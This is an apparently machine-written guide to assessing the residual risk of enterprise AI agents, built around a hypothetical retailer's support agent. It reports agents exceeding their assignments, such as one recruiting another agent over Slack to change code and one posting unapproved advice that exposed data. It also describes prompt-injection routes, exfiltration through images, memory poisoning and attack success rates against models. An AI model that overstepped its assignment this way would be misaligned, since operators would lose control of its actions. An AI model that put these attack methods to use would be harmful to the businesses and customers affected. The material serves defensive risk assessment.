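# Estimating and reporting the residual risk of language-model systems behind enterprise security controls

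## Residual risk and the controls around a language model

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put its protective measures in place. Security assessors have long estimated it for office networks, payroll systems and factory equipment, and they now have to estimate it for language models because organisations let these models read incoming email, search customer databases and spend money. The measures around the models are mostly familiar, such as accounts with limited permissions, isolated computing environments, logs and on-call staff. The model itself is the unfamiliar part, and it will sometimes do the wrong thing however carefully its makers trained it.

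### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes in text and continues it one fragment, or token, at a time. By itself, the model can only produce text. It acts on the world through a harness, the software that feeds it text, reads its output and carries out any request in that output to look up a record, send a message or run code. The functions the harness provides are the model's tools. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next step.

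*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "scaffolding software" for the harness and "SI agent", short for "super intelligence agent", for the agent. US federal agencies write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 required it, so the term implies nothing about ability.

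An assessor has to look at more than the model. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) count the prompts, stored memory, tool connections, monitoring and human operators as parts of the system, because text that does little in an isolated chatbot can do real damage when the agent reading it has permission to change a database.

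A hypothetical online retailer puts an agent on its customer-support inbox. The agent reads about 1,000 emails a day, looks up orders in the customer database, writes the replies and can refund up to $100 at a time without human approval. It runs in an isolated environment with restricted internet access.

### How the model goes wrong

In a prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model treats as instructions, against the wishes of whoever runs the system. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to forget its rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the instructions in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's program that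 asks a model to score each CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV ordering the model to approve the application, and the model may obey. The retailer's agent faces the same risk from every email it opens, and anyone can send it one.

People in web security tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers cured SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. David C argues that language models may never get such a cure, because a model has no separate channel for commands and predicts the next token from everything in the prompt. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favour its operator's instructions, marking outside text as untrusted or screening for suspicious content, but he still tells the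 owners of such systems to expect prompt injection to remain a residual risk. Clinton (2026) is deputy chief information security officer of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models and has every reason to report progress. *Zero risk isn't the job* does report progress, but it still puts the success rate of these attacks above zero.

Harm can also occur without an attacker. The support agent may misread an email and refund the wrong order, or it may do something that nobody asked for. Clinton describes a case of the second kind at his own company, Anthropic, which had an agent that helped engineers through production failures by reading system logs, running a Slack channel and drafting the report afterwards. In November 2025 the company moved the agent to a newer model without changing anything else, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During a failure, before any engineer had arrived,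 the agent found the cause in the logs and messaged another agent, which could write code, to ask for a fix. A human reviewed the change before it went live, so no damage followed. But Clinton's team had assessed an agent that could only read logs, post in Slack and draft documents, and it turned out that the agent could also use Slack to get another agent to write code.

NIST, NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Their definition therefore excludes a successful prompt injection and probably an ordinary mistake over a refund. The retailer loses money in each case, so its assessor counts injections, unrequested actions and ordinary mistakes.

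### The controls

Organisations control agents with the measures they already use for staff and software. Identity and access management is the system of accounts that determines who or what is logging in and what each account may open. Least privilege means granting an account only the permissions its task needs, so the support agent can open order records but not payroll. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent's work runs. If the isolation holds, a bad command damages only the sandbox.

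An egress allowlist is a list of the only outside destinations to which a system may send data. Clinton rates it the strongest control against prompt injection because an attacker who has hijacked an agent still has to get the data out. Security logging records what each account did and keeps the record where security staff will look for it. Incident response is the set of people, procedures and powers an organisation uses to notice trouble, stop the agent and repair the damage.

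These controls limit what the agent can do after it follows a hidden instruction, or how long it can keep doing it, but they don't make the model less likely to follow one. David C recommends putting most of the design effort into safeguards like these, which don't depend on a language model, because an operator can predict how they will behave.

### Inherent and residual risk

NIST's online glossary gives three definitions of *residual risk*. One comes from the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30), NIST's standard manual for assessors: "Portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied." The glossary defines the companion term, *inherent risk*, as the risk an organisation faces before its management acts directly to change it. It traces that term through a later NIST report to COSO, a body that writes guidance on corporate risk management.

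A company can apply a control that does not work. NIST notes in the manual that most weaknesses in information systems come either from controls that were never applied or from applied controls that "retain some weakness". So residual risk here means the risk that remains given how well the controls actually work, and inherent risk means the risk of the same system before any controls are counted.

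The support agent's inherent risk, meaning its risk without controls, is hypothetical because nobody runs it that way. Estimating it is still useful because it shows how much the agent's safety depends on the controls. When inherent risk is high and residual risk is low, a single careless change to the agent's permissions can bring most of the risk back.

### A risk is a scenario with numbers

NIST's manual describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it happens. A rating such as "Prompt injection: medium" includes neither. NIST asks for likelihood over a specific time frame, such as the next six months or year, and recommends describing risks as threat scenarios, which are sequences of events that end in harm. An assessor who follows this advice states the sequence of events, how often it is expected to happen in a given period, and the resulting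 loss.

The retailer's wrong refunds make an easy case. Suppose the logs from a pilot show that the agent refunds the wrong order about twice a month, at an average of $40. Over the next twelve months the retailer should expect

$$24 \text{ wrong refunds} \times \$40 = \$960.$$

The $100 limit caps the size of each loss but doesn't change how often mistakes happen. With the limit, 24 mistakes can cost at most $2,400; without it, a single mistake could fall on a $3,000 order. Some controls affect how often losses occur and others affect their size, so an assessor who describes both effects with one adjective cannot show what each control contributed.

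A risk statement for an attack has the same form: "Within the next twelve months, an outsider emails hidden instructions to the support agent, the agent follows them, and it sends the outsider another customer's address and order history." NIST estimates the likelihood that someone will start such an attack and the likelihood that it will cause harm once started, then combines the two. The pilot's logs help little with either estimate. For accidents, NIST points assessors to historical evidence and data. For attacks, it points them to the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target, all of which are harder to know, and it warns that adversaries change their methods when they meet a safeguard. The frequency estimate for the attack should therefore be a wider range than the one for the refunds.

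NIST treats any risk assessment as valid for a limited time, because systems and threats change. Anthropic's logs agent behaved differently as soon as it received a new model, even though its tools and permissions stayed the same. An estimate for the support agent should therefore include the model's version as well as a date.

### Two opposite errors

Both of the findings below are invented, and both concern the retailer's agent. A tester sends the support inbox an email with hidden instructions, receives a $100 refund that nobody owed him, and writes:

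> Critical. Prompt injection gives an attacker control of the support agent and, through it, of the company's systems. Full compromise.

The tester has evidence for one email and one refund. He did not test the agent's account permissions, the sandbox or the allowlist, which separate that refund from the rest of the company. David C proposes a better upper bound on the impact of prompt injection, the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. For the retailer, that means harm through refunds, order records and outgoing email, which is already serious. Any claim of further harm needs its own evidence that a control fails. Practitioners call the harm still possible after the controls are enforced the effective blast radius, and reporting "full compromise" means claiming that this radius covers everything.

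A colleague looks at the same result and writes:

> Informational. The agent runs in a sandbox without open internet access, so a successful injection has no impact. No action required.

The sandbox did not stop the refund. The agent's job is to pay refunds and answer customers, so the retailer built the sandbox to allow both. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore have it send money or put someone else's data in a reply without escaping the sandbox. The colleague also assumed that the sandbox was sound because it existed, which fits poorly with advice from NIST, NSA and CISA to build controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

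Whatever their severity scores, both findings are wrong in the same way, because each uses a fact about one component in place of an estimate for the system. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either finding, which is that anyone who can send an email can probably obtain refunds of up to $100 each. Nobody has yet tested how many refunds would go out before a person noticed.

### Who estimates and who accepts

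The assessor's job ends with the estimate. NIST says risk assessments are meant to inform decision makers, and cautions that they are often imprecise because they depend on the methods, the data and the skill of the people involved. Someone else with the authority to do so then decides whether the organisation will accept the stated residual risk, and that decision is recorded. This step is called risk acceptance. Clinton, whose teams use agents to help with risk paperwork, keeps it for humans.

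The right person to accept the risk at the retailer might be the head of customer service, who benefits from the agent and is accountable for its refunds, or a more senior executive if customer data is at stake. A statement that "the business accepts the risk" does not identify who accepted it. The assessor should not sign, because someone who has to defend the decision will be tempted to bias the estimate. The person must also be free to refuse. David C advises that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

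DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the NCSC's May 2026 guidance similarly calls for a human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent, its access, its safeguards and the consequences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, teams should decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it.

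### Where official guidance stands

The official list of controls for agents is unfinished. NIST maintains a general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and adapts it to particular kinds of system through overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, NIST's announcement of the AI project, defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from the standard baselines. NIST released the concept paper in August 2025 and planned at the time to publish a first draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began that October.

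NIST followed in January 2026 with an annotated outline for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, as in fraud scoring, and labelled it a discussion draft (NIST, 2026). On 20 October 2026 it gave the project its present name, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project page, last updated that day, still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as "proposed" use cases, so there is no NIST agent overlay against which a report could certify a deployment.

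Other agencies have moved faster, with more general advice. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint guidance on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security republished as *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is stricter than much current practice. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The retailer's agent handles customer records and money, so it arguably already falls outside this advice, and whoever accepts its risk ought to know that. The agencies also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency (quoted in Biometric Update, *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance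 for adopting agentic AI*).

The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models did things their operators had not authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access among the recommendations. The centre is still writing the formal guidance that will replace the interim advice. The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. One of them suits the retailer well. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises it as starting a deployment only after a structured risk assessment, and only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.

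The newest guidance is from CISA. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that the agency was urging tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. The guidance covers attackers who use AI to break in, not agents that an organisation runs itself.

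## Mapping what the system can reach and who can influence it

Before an assessor can estimate the risk of a scenario, someone has to find out what the agent reads, what it can do, and who acts on its output. The retailer's support agent looks up orders in a database of 400,000 customers. It drafts a reply to each email, and an employee checks the draft and sends it. It also issues refunds, which nobody checks. It saves short notes on the cases it has handled and rereads them when a similar case comes in.

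One program, the gateway, stands between the agent and the retailer's other systems. It is configured to release only the records of the customer whose email the agent is handling, and to pass outgoing traffic only to destinations on the egress allowlist. The assessor has not tested either limit yet. Because the gateway enforces both, a single fault in it could remove both.

### Four questions

Anthropic's security team asks four questions about each proposed agent, which Clinton published in July 2026. The first is what untrusted content the agent takes in, meaning anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email, web pages or public code. If there is none, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero and recommends moving quickly. At the retailer, every incoming email counts as untrusted content. So does part of the customer database, because customers type their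 own delivery instructions at checkout and a routine lookup can pass that text to the model.

Next, the team asks what actions the agent can take and under what identity. An agent that only reads poses less risk than one that also writes, and running code or opening network connections adds to the risk. Clinton is comfortable with an account that does a single job for the business, and with an employee's own login when that employee is at the keyboard and accountable. He worries about agents that carry a person's identity into systems the person isn't watching, because nobody can then say clearly who was responsible.

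The retailer's agent has its own single-purpose account, but it shares that account's access among everyone who emails it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with a company agent that works under company credentials and helps developers across the organisation. A developer who has no access to a code repository can ask the agent to fetch the contents. The retailer's customers have no access to the database themselves, so the assessor records that the agent's account acts on behalf of whoever sent the email. Senders are easy to forge, so it also matters how the gateway decides which customer an email belongs to.

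The third question is how large the blast radius would be if the agent went against its operator's intentions. Clinton estimates this quickly by multiplying scope (one file or the whole organisation) by severity (an annoyance, a data exposure or a true incident). The fourth is about observability, meaning whether staff can tell the agent's actions from a user's and whether the records reach the SIEM, the central system where security teams collect and search logs. The retailer's replies go out under an employee's name, so a harmful reply would look like the employee's own work unless the log also keeps the agent's draft.

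Clinton pairs the questions with a principle he calls least agency, which means granting only the capabilities needed to complete the task. An organisation can take this too far. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, over a year of internal deployments, agents with very narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information, and broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. It suggests letting an agent inspect more than it can change. For example, a support agent that could not see a customer's past orders would probably refund the wrong one more often.

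Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* has seven questions instead of four, and most are about whether a control exists, such as whether the agent has its own identity, whether it keeps a log of its actions and whether anyone has tested it with prompt injections. An assessor could answer yes to all seven and still not know which records the agent can open, so the list is more useful after the assessor has mapped the system.

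### Anthropic's incident-response agent

Clinton applies the four questions to Anthropic's production-failure agent, the one that asked another agent for a code fix. An engineer paged at two in the morning used to open a channel, find the right people and document everything while trying to fix the problem, and Anthropic wanted the agent to take over most of that routine work. Its three tools covered the Slack channel, the draft report and the production logs, which contained no personal data.

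The team's answers were reassuring. The team counted none of the content the agent read as untrusted, since the logs and the Slack workspace were Anthropic's own and an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account to plant anything there. The agent could only create new documents and post Slack messages. It could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or connect to outside systems. The worst outcome the team could think of was a few mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a channel that was already restricted. Every action reached the SIEM, so anything odd would surface within minutes.

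The claim that there was no untrusted content is debatable. Application logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as a requested web address or a mistyped username, so an outside attacker can put instructions in them. Clinton doesn't discuss this possibility, and the problem had a different cause.

In November 2025, the agent's model was upgraded from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, and nothing else about the agent changed. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the root cause in a stack trace, the list of program steps that a crash leaves behind. In its logged reasoning, the agent noted that it had done its assigned job and that the human had not arrived, then considered whether to fix the problem. It had no tool for changing code, so over Slack it asked another agent that had one. A human reviews that agent's changes.

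Anthropic reassessed the behaviour and kept it. The worst new outcome Clinton identifies is a code change that contains a production log line. Agents at Anthropic now routinely work together on incidents while people watch. Clinton concludes from the case that access and actions should be limited without relying on beliefs about what the current model can do. He also concludes that ordinary controls still work on an unpredictable agent, because the exchange took place in a channel that people could see and the only consequential step needed human review.

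The second lesson gives the original assessment slightly too much credit, because the review that caught the code change was part of the other agent's set-up and the four answers had not mentioned it. The answer about actions was correct about the agent's permissions but treated Slack only as a place to post text. Once another agent takes requests there, a Slack message can start work that the sender has no permission to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* therefore counts "services willing to act on its behalf" among an agent's effective capabilities, alongside its credentials and network routes. For every place an agent can write, the assessor should ask who or what reads the text and acts on it. At the retailer, an employee acts on the drafts, and the agent itself acts on the notes.

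Because of the first lesson, assessors can't accept the common argument that the model would never think of doing something. Even if that is true of the version in use, it may not be true of later ones. Clinton advises designing for the model of six months from now and warns against relying on elaborate prompts as controls, because developers tend to remove them as models improve.

### What the agent can reach and what it can finish

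OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for security chiefs, separates several things that Clinton's question about blast radius covers. The "reachable surface" is everything an agent can get to, including data, systems, actions and outside destinations. The "effective blast radius" is, as before, whatever harm the enforced controls still allow. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst result the agent can bring about before anyone or anything else has to make a separate decision.

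The reachable surface of the retailer's agent includes the 400,000 customer records, the refund function, the drafts, the notes and the allowlisted destinations. Its effective blast radius is much smaller if the gateway works as configured, because a hijacked agent would see only one customer's records at a time. If the gateway's record limit fails, the blast radius grows to include the whole database. The assessor can't determine the effective blast radius from a configuration file, because OpenAI's definition counts only controls that the organisation actually enforces.

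The maximum completed effect is a refund, because no other person or system has to approve it. The $100 limit applies to each refund, so the total depends on how many the agent can issue. A wrongful $100 refund for each of the day's 1,000 emails would cost $100,000, and an attacker can send more emails. The assessor needs to check whether the payment system also caps the daily total.

Replies are harder to classify. OpenAI discusses an agent, much like the retailer's, that summarises customer cases and drafts responses, and points out that human approval can limit what the agent sends but doesn't undo its reading of sensitive records. Approval also doesn't stop disclosure by another permitted route.

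An agent's assigned task is a poor guide to what it can reach and who can influence it. The Cline project, which makes a tool with millions of users, had an agent whose only task was to sort incoming issue reports, but the agent shared credentials with the system that publishes releases. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) describes how a prompt injection compromised the agent and led to an unauthorised release.

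An assessor should define "blast radius" in the written finding, because usage varies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* uses it for whatever one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is close to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. It also points out that a warning in the prompt does not reduce the blast radius, which is true under either definition. Telling the support agent never to open other customers' records may make a leak less likely, but the agent can still reach those records.

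### Two quick screens

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant instructions that make the agent collect the data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft, and Willison generally finds external communication the easiest to remove.

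Finding every outgoing route is difficult. Willison calls the routes almost limitless, because an agent can pass data through a web request, an image that loads from an outside server or a link that a user clicks. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes a case from May 2026 that matters to the retailer. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email their own user without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside servers. When the user opened such an email, the request for the image could leak links that let an attacker download the user's files.

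An employee at the retailer opens every draft to check it. If the support software loads images, the data could leave as soon as the draft is opened, before the employee decides what to do with it. The image request would come from the employee's computer, so it might bypass the gateway, which filters the agent's traffic. The assessor therefore adds the support software to the map.

The screen also doesn't cover harm other than data theft. On 1 June 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that people on Telegram were sharing instructions for tricking Meta's AI support assistant into resetting Instagram passwords. The assistant would add a new email address to an existing account as part of its normal reset procedure. Over that weekend, vandals briefly put pro-Iranian images on accounts including that of the Obama White House. The attackers didn't need the assistant to send them private data,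 because the reset itself gave them the accounts.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) had already addressed this gap. It lists three properties: an agent can (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change state or communicate externally. Meta holds that an agent should have at most two of these in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. From Krebs on Security's description, Meta's support assistant seems to have had all three.

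Meta explains the rule with an imaginary Email-Bot that receives a spam message telling it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer can let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from sensitive data, or let it send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has checked. The retailer uses the third option for replies, but its support agent still breaks the rule because refunds change state and nobody approves them. The retailer could have an employee approve each refund, which would use up much of the time the agent saves, or it could accept losses of $100 at a time. The rule is a yes-or-no test, so it can't help the retailer choose between these options.

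Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. He objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the assessor still has to decide which systems are sensitive, and people could reasonably disagree about a refund tool with a $100 limit.

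### Harm without an attacker

Both screens cover only harm that starts with hostile text, so an agent that reads only trusted material passes them and can still cause harm. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges among the things its rule does not cover.

Meta had a similar case in March 2026. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a question a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, which let engineers open company and user data they had no clearance to see for almost two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had done nothing except answer a question. As with Anthropic's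 Slack message, the damage came from somebody acting on the agent's text.

An agent can take a wrong action without exceeding its permissions. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent could renew it, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. The support agent could similarly issue a refund within its $100 limit to a customer whose parcel arrived intact, because that would end the complaint sooner.

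*Permitted but Unauthorized* studies this kind of overreach where several agents share systems and each has permissions far broader than its assignment. The paper argues that an agent should respect its assignment even when nothing technical stops it. It is reasonable to ask this of a model's developers, but an assessor still has to count what the permissions allow.

Guidance on agents also covers risks other than attacks. In *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, describes the joint guidance of May 2026 as covering risks from the agents' own behaviour as well as threats and vulnerabilities. Google defines a "rogue action" as one that departs from the user's intent, whether because of a reasoning error or an attack.

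### The scenario list

Mapping even a small agent can suggest dozens of risks, more than any assessor can estimate. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes a way to list these risks and shorten the list. Each entry names the part of the system involved, the harm, and one of three failure modes: the agent fails by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions. Assessors then score each risk's impact and likelihood from one to five and drop whatever falls below the organisation's thresholds. For a hypothetical research agent, thresholds of three for impact and four for likelihood cut 38 risks to 10.

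The three failure modes help check that the list doesn't contain only attacks. The thresholds need more care, because a cut-off on likelihood removes rare events however bad they would be, and the loss of 400,000 customer records could easily be one of them. The retailer's assessor therefore keeps any scenario with a very large possible loss, and the final list has five scenarios. The assessor also records what the list omits, including a compromised software supplier, which the retailer reviews separately.

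| Scenario | What starts it | What happens | What should limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of other customers' records | A hostile email | The agent opens records unrelated to the email, and the data reaches the sender | The gateway's two limits; the employee who sends replies |
| Wrongful refunds | A hostile email or the agent's own mistake | The agent pays refunds that nobody is owed | The $100 limit on each refund |
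| Misleading draft | Usually the agent's own mistake | The draft promises something the retailer doesn't offer, and the employee sends it | The employee |
| Poisoned memory | A hostile email | The agent saves a false note and relies on it in later cases | Nothing on the map so far |
| Runaway cost | A tool fault, a mistake or a flood of email | The agent repeats calls to the model and its tools, and the bill grows | A spending cap, if the retailer has set one |

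The misleading draft can cost the business money, though it may look minor beside the others. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots filling gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers leaving the business to pay for them. Air Canada lost a case over a discount that its website chatbot had described wrongly. The retailer has an employee between the system and the customer who will catch some of these errors, but a confidently worded mistake about the returns policy is easy to miss.

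Poisoned memory gets past the Rule of Two because Meta counts the three properties within a session, and a saved note lasts beyond the session that produced it. An attacker's email on Monday can leave a note saying that the company now sends order confirmations to a new address. On Thursday the agent may read that hostile note, now part of the retailer's own data, while answering someone else.

OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent again when it gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. Its checklist doesn't name a new model version, which was the only thing that changed in Anthropic's case. The retailer's assessor therefore adds a new model version to the conditions that make the list expire.

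The assessor estimates the disclosure scenario first, since it could affect the most people and depends on the most controls. Now that the map exists, the earlier risk statement for this attack should be widened to cover the records of any number of customers and any route by which the data reaches the outsider. For the loss to happen, the model must follow the hidden instructions, the gateway must release records it should hold back, and the data must get out, either in a reply that the employee sends or by a route that needs no approval.

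## Measuring how often the model can be turned

The disclosure scenario starts when the model follows instructions that an outsider hid in an email. Security testers measure how easily that happens with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Model developers publish these rates, and an assessor can also measure one for a particular deployment. A rate is only useful with a description of the test, because a model that looks safe in one test can look very vulnerable in another with a stronger attacker or a few hundred more tries.

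Developers publish their rates in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example because Anthropic tested the same model against several attackers and identified which model had answered each attack. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both came out in November, so an assessor should look up the card for the version in use.

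### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic's coding test has 40 scenarios in which an agent encounters an attacker's text while working on a programming task. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that improves its attacks through search, trial-and-error training and ideas from human testers. Shade makes 200 attempts at each scenario, or 8,000 in all. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

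Both of these are attack success rates, so two accurate headlines about the same test could differ by a factor of eight. The rate per attempt shows how much work an attacker must do to succeed. The rate per scenario, here 78% (31 of 40), is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. It depends on the number of tries, since Shade would presumably have succeeded in fewer than 31 scenarios with 10 tries at each. An attacker who wants the customer database has to succeed only once, so a low rate per attempt is not very reassuring when repeated tries take little effort.

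Anthropic also ran the test with probes switched on. Probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt, with the number of scenarios broken, out of 40, in brackets. In every row the model had "thinking" on, so it reasoned in writing before it acted.

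| Model | First attacker | First attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

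Against the stronger attacker, the probes cut the attack success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded fell by only two. The attacker needed more tries, and with 200 available it still succeeded in almost every scenario. Such detectors are most useful where something else limits the number of tries, such as a rule that blocks a sender after several flagged emails.

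Anthropic runs probes in many of its own products, but a company that builds its own agent on the model may not have them. The retailer's assessor should therefore quote a "with probes" figure only after confirming that the retailer's set-up includes them.

### Stronger attackers and fixed attacks

A single attacker isn't enough to compare two models. Opus 5 looks more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 under the first version of Shade, but much less resistant under the stronger version. The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93% without any change to the model, so the first figure mainly reflected the limits of the attacker.

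Fixed collections of attacks are weaker still, because nobody adjusts them to the system under test. In *The attacker moves second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their attacks to each defence. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks.

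The same gap appears in Anthropic's card. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports that in the benchmark's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time. Shade succeeded far more often with a single try.

A model's results on a benchmark can also change because the benchmark has changed. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 tries as 2.0%. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and started counting answers from substitute models. An assessor who compared the two figures without knowing this might conclude that Opus 5 had become easier to attack.

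The Shade results may overstate or understate the risk in a real deployment. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios it is scored on, and because real attackers don't know the target's set-up and risk being detected with every attempt. But Gray Swan trained the coding attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged against Fable 5.1, so an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. The retailer's case falls somewhere between, because outsiders can't see the agent's prompt or tools, but they know the inbox address and can buy access to the same kind of model to practise on. The assessor hasn't yet found out whether anyone would notice 50 strange emails among the day's 1,000.

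Rates from different developers are even harder to compare. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The gap suggests that instructions hidden in emails and files are the harder problem. But Sol's 3.77% rate is not evidence that it resists attacks better than Fable 5.1, whose rate was 9.26%, because the attackers and scenarios were different. TechRepublic also notes that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

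### Which model answered

Most of the coding attacks that succeeded in tests of Fable 5.1 succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic surrounds Fable 5.1 with classifiers, programs that look for high-risk requests about hacking or biology. When the hacking classifier fires, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Attacks hidden in coding tasks often look like hacking, so the classifier fired very often. In the first coding test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and that 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

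The stronger attacker produced the same pattern. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests and accounted for every success. The attacker succeeded on nearly nine in ten of those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The first row of the table therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8.

The classifier decided which requests reached Fable 5.1, and the attacks that looked least like hacking may also have been the weakest. The 2,826 failed attacks therefore don't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, and the test doesn't show how it would have handled the requests that Opus 4.8 got.

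A browser test shows the same thing on a smaller scale. Without extra safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attacks succeeded. Opus 4.8 took over from Fable 5.1 in 11% of attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes came from those attempts, a success rate of roughly one in six. When Fable 5.1 handled the attempt alone, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. On the fixed benchmark, however, Opus 4.8 did no worse than Fable 5.1. One attack in 1,653 succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with four in 5,471 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic correctly concludes that the switch did no harm on that benchmark, but the attacks may have been too weak to reveal a difference between the two models.

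So a safeguard meant to stop people from using the model for hacking made it easier to hijack. An attacker who knew this might add hacking-related text to an email to get the older model. The effect has probably shrunk in Fable 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's early testing the hacking classifier blocked about 60% fewer requests than in Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 still answering the blocked ones. If Opus 4.8 answers less often, the September rates no longer describe the product. Assessors should log which model answered each try, because it may not be the one named in the contract.

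### Interface and settings

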